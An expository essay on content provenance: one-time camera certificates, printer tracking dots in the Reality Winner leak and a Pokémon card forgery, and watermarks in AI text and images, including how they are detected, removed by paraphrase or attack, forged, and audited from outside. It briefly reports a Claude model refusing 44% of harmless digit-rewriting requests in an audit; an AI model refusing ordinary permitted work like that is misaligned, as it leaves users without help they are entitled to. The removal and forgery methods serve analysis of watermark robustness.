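*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes that each camera sign all its pictures with its own private key, linked to a certificate from the manufacturer. The signature gives a verifier strong evidence that an authentic sensor captured the picture and that certified software processed it. But when a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone who has two of its pictures can also see that they came from the same device.

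In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Google's account of its design, Lynch and Hanna (2025) warn that a stranger can connect someone's named and anonymous photographs if they carry the same public key. Sensor noise creates the same risk, but comparing two keys is much quicker and gives a definite answer.

The danger is greater on a phone than on a camera like the Z6III, whose owners had to register before they could sign anything. Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, attach Content Credentials to every JPEG their built-in camera app takes. Many of their users will never have thought about signatures, and more people will be in that position as California's new law requires camera makers to offer origin records.

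Google's solution is to use each key and certificate for only one image. The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The phone then sends the public key to Google's certificate authority, along with evidence from its hardware, called Key Attestation. This evidence shows that the chip created the key and that the phone is genuine and started up with an approved version of Android. It also shows how recently the phone received security updates and which app asked for the certificate.

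If the evidence is satisfactory, the authority signs a certificate for the new public key without asking for a user account. The camera app signs one photograph with the private key, and the next photograph gets a different key and certificate.

Each certificate eventually expires, so the photograph also needs a time-stamp. An offline phone cannot contact a time-stamp authority, so the Pixel produces its own time-stamps. It keeps a clock in a protected part of the system, where the user cannot adjust it. The clock is synchronised while the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off.

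A viewer who checks the finished picture learns that Pixel Camera produced it on a genuine phone, but not which phone. Tracking dots, by contrast, identify the individual printer.

The design hides the link between a user's pictures from both other people and Google, but the protection against Google is weaker. Other people have no shared key to compare, whatever Google does. Google's servers, however, receive the certificate requests and the IP addresses they come from. Lynch and Hanna say the certificate authority has a strict policy against logging IP addresses or any other information that could tie a certificate to a user. Users have to trust Google to follow and keep this policy, much as printer owners had to trust Xerox's assurance that it identified machines only in counterfeiting cases.

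Lynch and Hanna also write that one-time keys make it "cryptographically impossible" to link two images. That is true of the keys, but a stranger may still connect the images by their sensor noise, a recorded location, or a recognisable kitchen in the background.

*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes a different compromise. Its cameras would send encrypted tokens to the manufacturer and use shared tables of keys, so each key would identify only a group of cameras. The manufacturer could confirm that one of its cameras took the picture but could not track a particular photographer. The photographer's privacy would depend on how many cameras shared each table. A group of companies would keep the records on a shared ledger, separate from the picture, so they would survive if a social media site stripped the file's metadata.

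### What one-time certificates cost

Hiding the link between pictures makes revocation harder. Suppose someone breaks into a phone that has signed 2,000 photographs and uses it to produce false ones, three of which are discovered. If the phone used a lasting certificate, the issuer could revoke all 2,000 signatures in one step. But if it used one-time certificates, and Google really cannot tell which ones went to the same phone, Google could revoke only the three it knows about.

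A flaw in a whole model, like Nikon's, would be worse. If a million phones had each signed 2,000 pictures, the issuer would have two billion certificates to revoke. It could instead withdraw trust from the authority that signed those certificates, but this would also invalidate any sound ones the authority had signed. Future pictures are easier to deal with, because Google can see from the hardware evidence which phones lack a security update and refuse them new certificates.

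One-time certificates also make the optional revocation check more revealing. When a validator checks one, the issuer learns that somebody is viewing a specific picture, rather than just one of the many pictures signed with a camera's lasting certificate. Making the check compulsory, as Golaszewski and colleagues recommend, would therefore require a more private method than C2PA now allows.

A lasting certificate would let police investigators immediately group abuse images by camera, and the manufacturer might be able to name the buyer. Investigators lose both leads with one-time certificates, and Google's records should not help either if the company keeps to its policy.

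This loss is probably smaller than it sounds. A criminal who knew about a lasting certificate could strip it from the file, so the police would mainly catch people who did not know about it, as they did with printer dots. The police can still compare sensor noise, although this has become less reliable because recent phones share some patterns.

One-time certificates also reduce the harm a forger can do to a particular person. Someone who stole the long-term key from Alice's camera could sign an incriminating picture that pointed to her. A picture signed with a stolen one-time key would point only to some Pixel phone. If the thief used the key twice, the reuse would show that something was wrong.

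If an anonymous photographer doesn't use a one-time certificate, her alternative is often to remove the signature. This keeps others from identifying her by comparing keys, but it also removes the evidence that a camera took the picture.

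## Printer dots in a leak case, a masking tool and a forgery case, 2017 to 2025

Someone who prints a page usually cannot turn off the dots, whereas a photographer can strip the signature from a file before sharing it. Many people first heard of the dots in June 2017, when the FBI arrested a woman for sending a printed intelligence report to journalists, and readers found them on the pages the journalists published.

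### The pages that The Intercept published

On 5 June 2017 the news website The Intercept published a partly redacted top-secret report by the US National Security Agency (NSA), as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker records. According to the Benton Institute's *Top-Secret NSA Report Details Russian Hacking Effort Days Before 2016 Election*, the report described how Russian military intelligence attacked at least one American supplier of voting software and sent deceptive emails to more than 100 local election officials. A few hours later, the Justice Department announced charges against Reality Winner, a 25-year-old linguist who worked for an NSA contractor in Augusta, Georgia.

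By the next day, readers had noticed yellow dots on the first and last pages. Robert Graham, a security researcher, showed how to read them in Errata Security's *How Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017). He enlarged a blank part of the published file, inverted its colours to make the dots stand out, and entered their positions into EFF's decoding program. Nieman Lab quotes his result, which was that a printer with model number 54 and serial number 29535218 had printed the page on 9 May 2017 at 6:20. Another reader, Tim Bennett, got the same date and time but ran the two numbers together as 5429535218. The 54 may come from the column that EFF never deciphered, in which case "model number" was Graham's guess.

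So the published pages carried dots that anyone could read. Graham also argued that the NSA logs every job on its printers and could use the log to match the page to a person, but he had no evidence that it had done so.

### What the FBI said identified Winner

The government's account comes mainly from Justin Garrick, the FBI agent in charge of the case. In *Application for a Search Warrant*, Garrick (2017) swore on 3 June that The Intercept had contacted the NSA four days earlier and given it a copy of the report to check. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested to the NSA that somebody had printed them and carried them out of the building. The NSA audited its records and found that six people had printed the report. It then searched their desk computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's.

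The emails had nothing to do with the leak. In late March, Winner had used her personal account to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and The Intercept had confirmed her subscription. The NSA did not issue the report until 5 May. On 9 May, according to Garrick, Winner searched the NSA's classified system, found the report and printed it, although it was unrelated to her work. She printed no other intelligence report that month.

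The Intercept's checks provided another lead. On 24 May, one of its reporters sent pictures of the pages to a government contractor he knew and said the pages had come by post from Augusta, where Winner lived. The contractor thought the document was fake, but he told the NSA about the exchange on 1 June.

Garrick gave more detail in court that September. The pictures The Intercept sent to the NSA showed both the report and an attachment, according to the transcript (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia, *Detention Hearing*, 2017). Only two of the six people had printed both, and of those two, only Winner appeared to have had contact with The Intercept.

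FBI agents searched Reality Winner's home on 3 June. The Washington Times (2017) reported that she at first denied sending the report, then confessed after the agents said they could prove she had printed it. Garrick (2017) states in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that she admitted printing the report, taking it from her office and posting it to The Intercept. She pleaded guilty a year later and was sentenced to five years and three months, as Martinez (2018) reported in *NSA leaker Reality Winner sentenced to more than five years in prison*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) said in *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* that this would be the longest term any federal defendant had served for an unauthorised disclosure to the media.

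### Whether the dots helped to catch her

Many people believe that the dots gave Winner away. Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017) stated this as fact in its headline and cited Graham's post as evidence. TU Dresden's press release *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) said that the authorities had "reportedly" used the dots to identify and convict Winner.

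The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor in Georgia Charged With Removing and Mailing Classified Materials* dates her arrest to 3 June, two days before The Intercept posted anything. This rules out the more cautious suggestion in the Los Angeles Times (2017) that The Intercept "may" have exposed her by posting an image that contained the code. If the dots helped, the NSA must have read them on a copy it had received before publication.

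Anzuoni writes that The Intercept's copy did include the dots. Garrick's statements don't settle whether the images sent to the NSA showed them. In court he called the images photographs, and a photograph that shows a crease may be too blurred to show dots a tenth of a millimetre wide. But The Intercept may equally have sent the NSA the sharp images it later published.

Garrick does not mention the dots in either affidavit when he sets out the evidence against Winner, and Anzuoni notes that the government's announcements of the arrest did not mention them either. This does not prove that nobody used them, because Garrick states in both affidavits that he left out some of what he knew, and at the hearing he read out answers to two questions that government agencies had approved in advance.

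The evidence Garrick presented makes it less likely that the dots mattered. If the NSA had been able to read a serial number and a time to the minute, it could probably have matched the page to one of the six people's print jobs, which would have been much stronger evidence than an email about a podcast. The dots had been public knowledge for more than twelve years, so the government had little reason to hide such a match unless it hoped future leakers had not heard of them.

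The print log therefore probably led the NSA to Winner, and the dots at most confirmed what it already knew. That week, Fortune (2017) similarly called the traces on her work computers a "far bigger giveaway". Sophos News (2018) suggested only that the dots might have been one of many clues.

The NSA's log also made the dots less useful in Winner's case. The log showed that six people had printed the report, so the dots could only have shortened that list. An investigator with an anonymous leaflet has no such list and needs the serial number in the dots to find the printer at all.

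The log and the emails could also have misled the investigators. If one of the other five had mailed the report, Winner would still have been the only person on the list who had written to The Intercept. Her podcast request would have drawn suspicion to her, and printing a report she did not need for her job would have added to it. Her confession is much stronger evidence than the emails that led the agents to her.

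The Intercept warned readers in its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) that the FBI's account of how it had found Winner was unproven. A month later, its editor admitted in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017) that the website's practices had fallen short of its standards at several points. The Intercept (2020) called its process of authenticating the document flawed, though it explained that checking a document from an unknown source was always going to be risky.

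Retyping the report would have removed the crease and any dots from the copy the NSA saw. But the NSA would still have recognised its own report and could have checked who had opened or printed it. Without the crease to suggest a paper copy, it might have had to investigate more people, but Winner would still have been among them. The postmark was a separate clue, which the reporter could have withheld only by not mentioning it to the contractor.

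### Adding dots to hide a code

A year after the arrest, four computer scientists at TU Dresden, a German university, published a program that could read and mask tracking dots. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) presented the research behind it. According to TU Dresden, Timo Richter developed the program as part of his master's thesis, and the researchers used 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Some of the prints came from DFKI, a German artificial intelligence research centre that had studied the dots in 2005.

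Sophos News reports that the researchers found four pattern formats, and TU Dresden says some had not been identified before. EFF had decoded only the DocuColor format. EDRi's explanation that a handful of companies made the print engines for many brands could account for 18 manufacturers using so few formats, but the manufacturers could also have agreed on common codes. The Dresden program, DEDA, finds the dots in a scan and decodes them, automating the slow work that EFF's volunteers had done by eye.

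The researchers also asked the manufacturers about the marks. Most declined to comment. One referred them to Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could tell them anything about the technology.

The wider research project set out to help investigators. TU Dresden's *Project Description* explains that police may need to identify the printer behind a forged identity document, and that the group was looking for inherent traces left by mechanical imperfections and differences in construction. But Richter also wanted to protect people who expose wrongdoing in companies or government. His colleague Stephan Escher pointed out that few people realise that printed paper can identify them too. DEDA can be used by an examiner to trace a page or by a printer's owner to make tracing harder.

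Users cannot easily stop a printer from adding its dots, but they can print more dots around them. According to a German press release from TU Dresden (2018), the masking tool adds dots in empty positions until nobody can recognise or decode the original code.

The DocuColor grid shows why this can work. An extra dot there turns a 0 into a 1. If extra dots fill every position, each column adds up to 127, whether the printer encoded 43, 65 or any other number. All 100 million eight-digit serial numbers then remain possible. The parity checks cannot restore the code, because the extra dots hide the check dots too.

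An examiner can still see that somebody has tampered with the code on a masked page, and that may be a clue in an office where few people know about the dots. The masking also fails if the examiner can tell the added dots from the printer's own, for instance by slight differences in size or position.

Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, found that DEDA detected no code on a page from a Xerox PrimeLink C9065 or on one from a DocuColor printer, even though ultraviolet light showed that the DocuColor page was marked. Anzuoni wondered whether manufacturers had changed their codes because of the publicity about DEDA, or whether these printers used a format that DEDA did not recognise. The second explanation is simpler, since 141 printers are a small sample of those in use. A poor scan could also explain the failures.

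Anzuoni reports that the masking function worked immediately. But a program that cannot read a code may also locate its gaps incorrectly, so extra dots on the page do not prove that the original code is unreadable. Police with the manufacturers' help may recognise formats that the Dresden researchers never saw. Yellow dots also cannot hide a code made by shifting other parts of the print, which EFF had warned about the year before.

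DEDA would probably not have protected Winner, even if it had existed in 2017. It can change the marks on a page, but the NSA's log would still have recorded who printed the report. Installing unapproved software on an NSA computer would probably have left another record for investigators.

### Whom the delay affected

In October 2005, EFF published a guide that let anyone read the DocuColor code, nearly thirteen years before the Dresden program, DEDA, appeared. The idea of masking the dots is somewhat older than DEDA. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* discusses "Printer watermark obfuscation", a 2014 paper by Maya Embar, Louis McHough and William Wesselman that came nine years after EFF's guide.

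The delay did little harm to people who knew about the dots and could choose their printer, because they could print in black and white or use a machine that did not add dots. It mattered more to people who needed colour and had only an office or copy-shop printer. Some of them may have decided not to print lawful material because they could not do so anonymously.

An earlier masking tool would not have helped most people, because they had never heard of the dots and needed the manufacturers to tell them. Anzuoni learned of the dots only after years of publishing, then found them in nearly all of the press's books and magazines, including a visual essay on political resistance in Hong Kong. No program could mask the dots in copies that readers already owned.

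The delay also helped the police, since a counterfeiter can use a masking tool as easily as a pamphleteer can. No one knows how many lawful writers the dots exposed in those years. Investigators who find someone through a serial number do not have to say so in public, and the Winner case shows how hard it is for outsiders to work out which clue mattered.

### Pokémon cards from 1996, printed in 2024

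In January 2025 collectors of the Pokémon trading card game used tracking dots to expose what appeared to be a large group of forgeries. The cards were supposedly prototypes that the game's designers had used for testing in 1995 and 1996. Certified Guaranty Company (CGC), an American business that authenticates collectibles, had accepted them as genuine. Sceptical collectors decoded yellow dots on many of the cards and found printing dates in 2024.

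CGC acknowledged the problem and asked owners to return all the prototype and playtest cards it had graded from this group so that it could investigate. The request covered cards whose dots nobody had read as well as those that the collectors had challenged, so any genuine prototypes in the group also came under suspicion.

A wrong printer clock is a poor explanation here, because someone in 1996 would have had to set it 28 years ahead. Some codes, like DocuColor's, store only the last two digits of the year, but "24" would still mean 2024, since colour laser printers did not exist in 1924.

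The test can expose a forgery but cannot prove that a card is genuine. A 2024 date shows that a card is not from 1996, but a card without dots may still be a forgery from an inkjet or some other unmarked printer. A 1996 date would not prove much either, because a forger can set a printer's clock back or print a false code.

The collectors could do this only because the code was readable. If the manufacturers had encrypted the dots, the collectors would have needed help from a manufacturer or the police, who had little reason to spend time on trading cards. Twenty years after EFF published its guide, the collectors used that kind of knowledge to protect buyers from a fraud that an expert grading company had missed.

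Whoever printed the cards probably did not know about the dots, or did not expect collectors to look for them, although newspapers had been writing about them since 2004. This suggests that an embedded mark can still expose people long after it stops being secret. The case does not show what share of forgers remain unaware, because a forger who avoids the dots is much less likely to be caught by them.

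The dots were far more decisive in the card case than in Winner's. The collectors wanted to know when the cards were made, and the dots gave the date, so they did not need a sales database, a print log or the name of the printer's owner. The FBI wanted to know who had leaked a report, and it would still have needed the NSA's records to identify that person from a serial number and a time. Anyone trying to find the forger of the cards would also need records beyond the dots.

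The consequences also fell on different people in each case. Graham and other outsiders read the dots on Winner's pages after her arrest, too late to affect how the FBI found her, but their findings embarrassed The Intercept and warned other sources. The Dresden researchers read their sample prints to learn how the codes worked, not to expose anyone. The Pokémon collectors exposed a false claim about the cards and a failure by CGC, and the owners were left with cards that might be worthless.

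A forger could have hidden the year 2024 by masking the dots on the cards. But a collector who recognised the masking would have asked why a card supposedly from 1996 carried a pattern that researchers developed decades later.

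## Watermarks in AI text and images, 2022 to 2026

A printer can hide a code in the white space of a page. But when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email, only the words carry over, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words.

Language models can be watermarked because they choose words partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally a random number determines the choice. A watermarking program instead calculates a number from a secret key and the last few words. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and test whether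 the words match it more often than they would by chance.

### From Aaronson's proposal to Claude

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed this method in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He presented his OpenAI projects that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. According to ZME Science, he said a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

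OpenAI never used the method. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company feared, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor. A company runs this risk when it marks its output and its competitors don't, which helps to explain why text watermarks spread mainly after European rules began to require marking.

Google DeepMind was the first to use a text watermark on a large scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described SynthID-Text, which by then was marking the responses of Google's Gemini chatbot. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many older ones.

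Claude's watermark adds no hidden characters and, according to Anthropic, contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation. It is a zero-bit watermark, so a detector can determine only whether it is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an account number.

### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It combines the key with the preceding tokens (four in Google's experiments) and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and ties are broken at random.

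Dathathri and colleagues illustrate this with eight candidates and three rounds. Suppose that in the weather sentence the program draws "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "windy" once, and that the key produces these scores (the draws and scores are invented):

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, three copies of "overcast" are paired with copies of "grey", and the fourth is paired with "windy". "Overcast" loses every time, which leaves three copies of "grey" and one of "windy". In the second round, "windy" beats one copy of "grey", and the other two copies of "grey" are paired with each other. "Grey" then beats "windy" in the final, and the model writes "grey".

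"Overcast" was the most likely word and lost because of its first score. If the previous four tokens had been different, the scores would have been different too, and it might have won. Averaged over all possible scores, each word appears as often as it would without a watermark, because the two candidates in a pair are equally likely to have the higher score. Google also describes a version with more than two candidates in each match, which makes the watermark stronger but changes the model's probabilities and reduces quality somewhat.

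The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recalculates the scores of every token from the tokens before it, and takes the average:

Score = sum of all the 0s and 1s ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

Unmarked text averages about 0.5. The word "grey" in the example contributes two 1s out of three, so text with many such choices averages more than 0.5. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because every round reduces the variety among the candidates.

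If the same preceding tokens recur in a response, the program leaves the next choice unmarked. Otherwise, the key would favour the same word each time, and the model could get stuck in a loop.

To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google sent some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and compared the ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 0.3% on each model, while changing only the random seed on Llama changed it by 1.5%.

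Given these results, a watermark is unlikely to make ordinary prose noticeably worse. But no provider has released matching outputs with the watermark on and off, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Claude.

### Why some text carries little signal

The tournament has an effect only if different words enter it. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, all eight candidates will be that word about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and in those cases it will win whatever the key is. Anthropic's examples of such predictable text are the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" and the number after "2 + 2 =". Computer code often has to be exact too, though its comments allow more choice of words.

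When Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, it leaves little watermark signal. Nearly all the words are still the person's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. But a translation by Claude is fully marked, because Claude chooses every word. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a strong watermark even though the argument is the student's own. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

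Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, and that training on human feedback can also make their output less varied.

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in only 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models. At 400 tokens, they detected it in 59% on one model and 56% on the other. For code, marked samples scored higher than unmarked ones 55% and 57% of the time, barely better than the 50% that guessing would give.

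Imagine a teacher who tests 1,000 essays of 200 tokens, of which 100 came from such a model. At these rates the detector would flag 39 of the 100 marked essays and 9 of the 900 others. Nearly one flagged student in five would be innocent, and 61 marked essays would pass. (The class is invented, and Claude's detector may do better or worse, since Anthropic has not published its settings or error rates.)

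### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler watermark. It uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the probability of green tokens before the model selects the next one. When one token is already almost certain to come next, the increase makes little difference.

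The detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond those expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. The table shows the result for two passages in which 65% of the tokens are green and γ is 0.5.

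| | 200 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | 130 | 32.5 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 100 | 25 |
| Typical chance variation | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| z | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Unmarked texts per 10 million that would score as high | about 110 | about 170,000 |

(This is an illustration and does not give the error rates of Claude's or Gemini's detector. A real passage of 50 tokens would have 32 or 33 green ones.)

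The two passages have the same share of green tokens, but one is four times as long as the other. A detector lenient enough to flag the shorter passage as marked would raise about 1,500 times as many false alarms as one that flagged only the longer passage.

The calculation assumes that each token in an unmarked text has an independent chance of being green, but repeated phrases break this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from a single chance result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

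"A Watermark for Large Language Models" reports detecting 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small, older model at a threshold of z = 4, which should produce about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. That is far better than the 39% for SynthID-Text, probably partly because the green list changes the model's probabilities more, and partly because the older model was less certain about its next word. Most of the missed passages were predictable, typically text that the model had memorised.

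### Marks in the pixels

Google also uses the name SynthID for its image watermark, which works differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder scores how likely any given picture is to contain the mark.

In training, the decoder receives marked and unmarked pictures, and the program adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce missed marks and false alarms. The program limits how much the encoder can change a picture, which keeps the mark invisible. It also crops, rotates, compresses or recolours pictures before passing them to the decoder, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive such edits.

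To interpret a score, Google can compare it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

If 9 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the one being tested, p is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%. This method assumes that the unmarked pictures resemble those people will submit, whereas the green-list formula assumes that chance behaves like a series of coin tosses. The detector can also return no verdict when the score is unclear.

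By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant of Google's watermark for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked pictures, while the best competing system detected 90.62%. When they combined several edits at full strength, SynthID-O still detected 98.06%.

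At a 0.1% false positive rate, a website that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million. It would need a stricter threshold, and would then miss more marked pictures.

SynthID-O is a watermark that carries a 136-bit message, and its decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly after everyday edits. If errors were independent, it would read the whole message correctly only about 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures, and a designer can use some of the bits to correct errors in the others. Still, a message that identifies a customer needs more protection than a mark that only has to be present, because a misread message could point to the wrong account.

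Claude attaches a signed record called a Content Credential to supported image files instead of changing their pixels. A screenshot loses this record but keeps a SynthID mark if the copy is not too degraded. Anyone with suitable software can check a Content Credential, but detecting a SynthID mark requires Google's decoder.

### Traces that AI models leave unintentionally

An examiner who finds no watermark can look for inherent traces, which in text are habits of style. Anthropic mentions, for example, that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect. Commercial detection programs such as Pangram rely on such habits because their makers do not have the providers' keys. Dathathri and colleagues warn that these programs do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and may mislabel writing as AI-generated more often when the writer is a non-native speaker.

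An image model may repeat small irregularities in the fine detail of its pictures, and an examiner could in principle isolate them much as they would a camera's. But every copy of an AI model contains the same numbers, so the irregularities could identify the model but not the computer or the user. The examiner would also need new reference pictures whenever the company updated the model.

Gowal and colleagues consider detectors of AI-generated images less reliable than watermarks, and expect attributing images with detectors to become harder as models improve. Google has an interest in promoting its own watermark, but this prediction is plausible because developers train their models to avoid visible flaws. Still, if a model does not watermark its pictures, such flaws may be all an examiner can look for. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off its watermark, and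 Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult.

### Removing a mark

The 99.98% figure for SynthID-O measures resistance to ordinary edits, not to deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they focused on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack after which the detector no longer found the mark in any of 20 SynthID images, with little visible loss of quality. An older method had removed none. Twenty images are a small sample, but 20 successes would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 86%. On nine other image watermarks, the detectors read an average of 53% of the message bits correctly after the attack, compared with 50% from guessing. The attack did not require access to any detector, so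 restricting access would not have stopped it.

Cao and colleagues also built a program that recognises pictures their attack has altered. With it, a platform could at least tell that someone had tampered with the mark, as an examiner can tell when printer dots have been masked.

Text watermarks withstand small edits fairly well. In the strictest version of the green-list method, every token is green. Someone who changed 200 of 1,000 tokens without knowing the lists would still leave about 800 green, which gives a z-score of about 19. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that even an attacker who knew the lists would have to change about a quarter of a long text to remove the watermark.

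Paraphrasing is much more effective at defeating watermark detection. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a research watermark, different from SynthID, on two open models. After another AI had paraphrased the marked texts, the detector recognised only 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from the other. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased in the same way. The paraphrases kept much of the original content. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1, they scored 0.63 for similarity of meaning to the originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

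Aaronson names translation as another weakness, since it replaces every word but keeps the ideas. He thinks the interesting question is whether a watermark could be placed in the ideas. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that rewriting a text to remove its watermark can make it worse, because someone who does not know where the marks are has to change many words.

Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrites every sentence, but not if the rewriting is done by a second AI that doesn't watermark its output, because the text is then entirely machine-written and has no mark.

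Users can also avoid the watermark without removing it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking efforts focused mainly on images and audio. Six of the older Claude models on Anthropic's list may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

### Forging a mark

A forged AI watermark could discredit a genuine photograph. For example, a politician's ally could add a convincing one to an embarrassing picture and then present it as proof that the picture was fake.

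Some image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so a watermark can be a hidden pattern in the starting noise. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. *PGID* (2026) reports that attackers can remove such marks and forge them on other images, and proposes a detector that recovers removed marks and rejects forged ones. This defence is useful, but attackers may adapt once they know how it works.

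*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that a person can also replace an image's watermark with a new one. Whoever marked the image last can then plausibly claim to have made it. This is a greater problem in copyright disputes than in identifying AI images, because a copyright claim depends on whose mark is in the image.

Google has considered keeping a compact digital description of each image its models produce. A picture would count as Google's only if it had the right watermark and matched a stored description. A forger could copy a watermark onto a real photograph, but the photograph would not match anything in the database. Gowal and colleagues note that storage costs and false matches grow with the size of such a database, so the company would have to delete old entries, and the second check could then no longer protect against a forgery.

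Dathathri and colleagues list forgery among the unsolved weaknesses of text watermarks too. A mark on text can also mislead without an attack. Anyone can ask Claude to rephrase another person's letter, then circulate the marked version as evidence that the person used AI. The watermark would be genuine, as was Nikon's signature on the picture of a pug flying an airliner.

### What outsiders can check without the key

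In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm, without the key or Anthropic's detector, that Claude's text has a watermark. The audit began with a published test in which a model repeats a sentence ending in a row of digits, then adds a random word from a list of four. If a watermark uses fixed keys, the same digits should favour the same word whatever the rest of the sentence is.

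The test detected SynthID-Text in a small open model that Desyatirikov had marked. Ten versions of the test detected nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. One possible reason is the rule that leaves a choice unmarked after a repeated sequence of tokens. If Claude's version also counts tokens in the user's request, copying digits from the request would turn off the watermark in the text the test checks. Desyatirikov produced this effect in the open model by changing only that rule, but does not know whether Claude works the same way.

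In a new test in September 2026, Desyatirikov gave Claude a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked for it without spaces, so the model produced a sequence of tokens that was not in the request. On Fable, changing only the last digit moved the share of answers with one particular fruit by up to 57 percentage points. The same change moved it by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, two models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked.

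But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which could have distorted the result. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that such a pattern would make the verdict inconclusive, so the verdict was inconclusive. An unmarked open model also showed a difference of 59 points in a similar test, so a large difference does not prove that a watermark is present.

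Stronger evidence came in November, when Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as marked. On the same prompts, Sonnet 5's difference rose from 12 points to 47, without any refusals, and the digits that favoured each fruit were much the same as on Fable. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no difference, and it is unclear why. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark with shared keys is the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern. The before-and-after comparison on Sonnet 5 supports this well, provided Anthropic changed nothing else about the model.

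Even this careful audit could show only that some Claude models probably have a watermark. Outsiders need access to Anthropic's detector to measure how often it finds the mark in an ordinary essay and how often it wrongly flags a human writer.

### Who may use the detector

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed their method so that a provider could either publish the detector or keep it on its own servers. Publishing it gives forgers the secret key. Keeping it on a server protects the key, but if the public can query the detector, attackers can still test whether their altered copies have lost the mark. The provider can limit queries per account, but an attacker can open several accounts.

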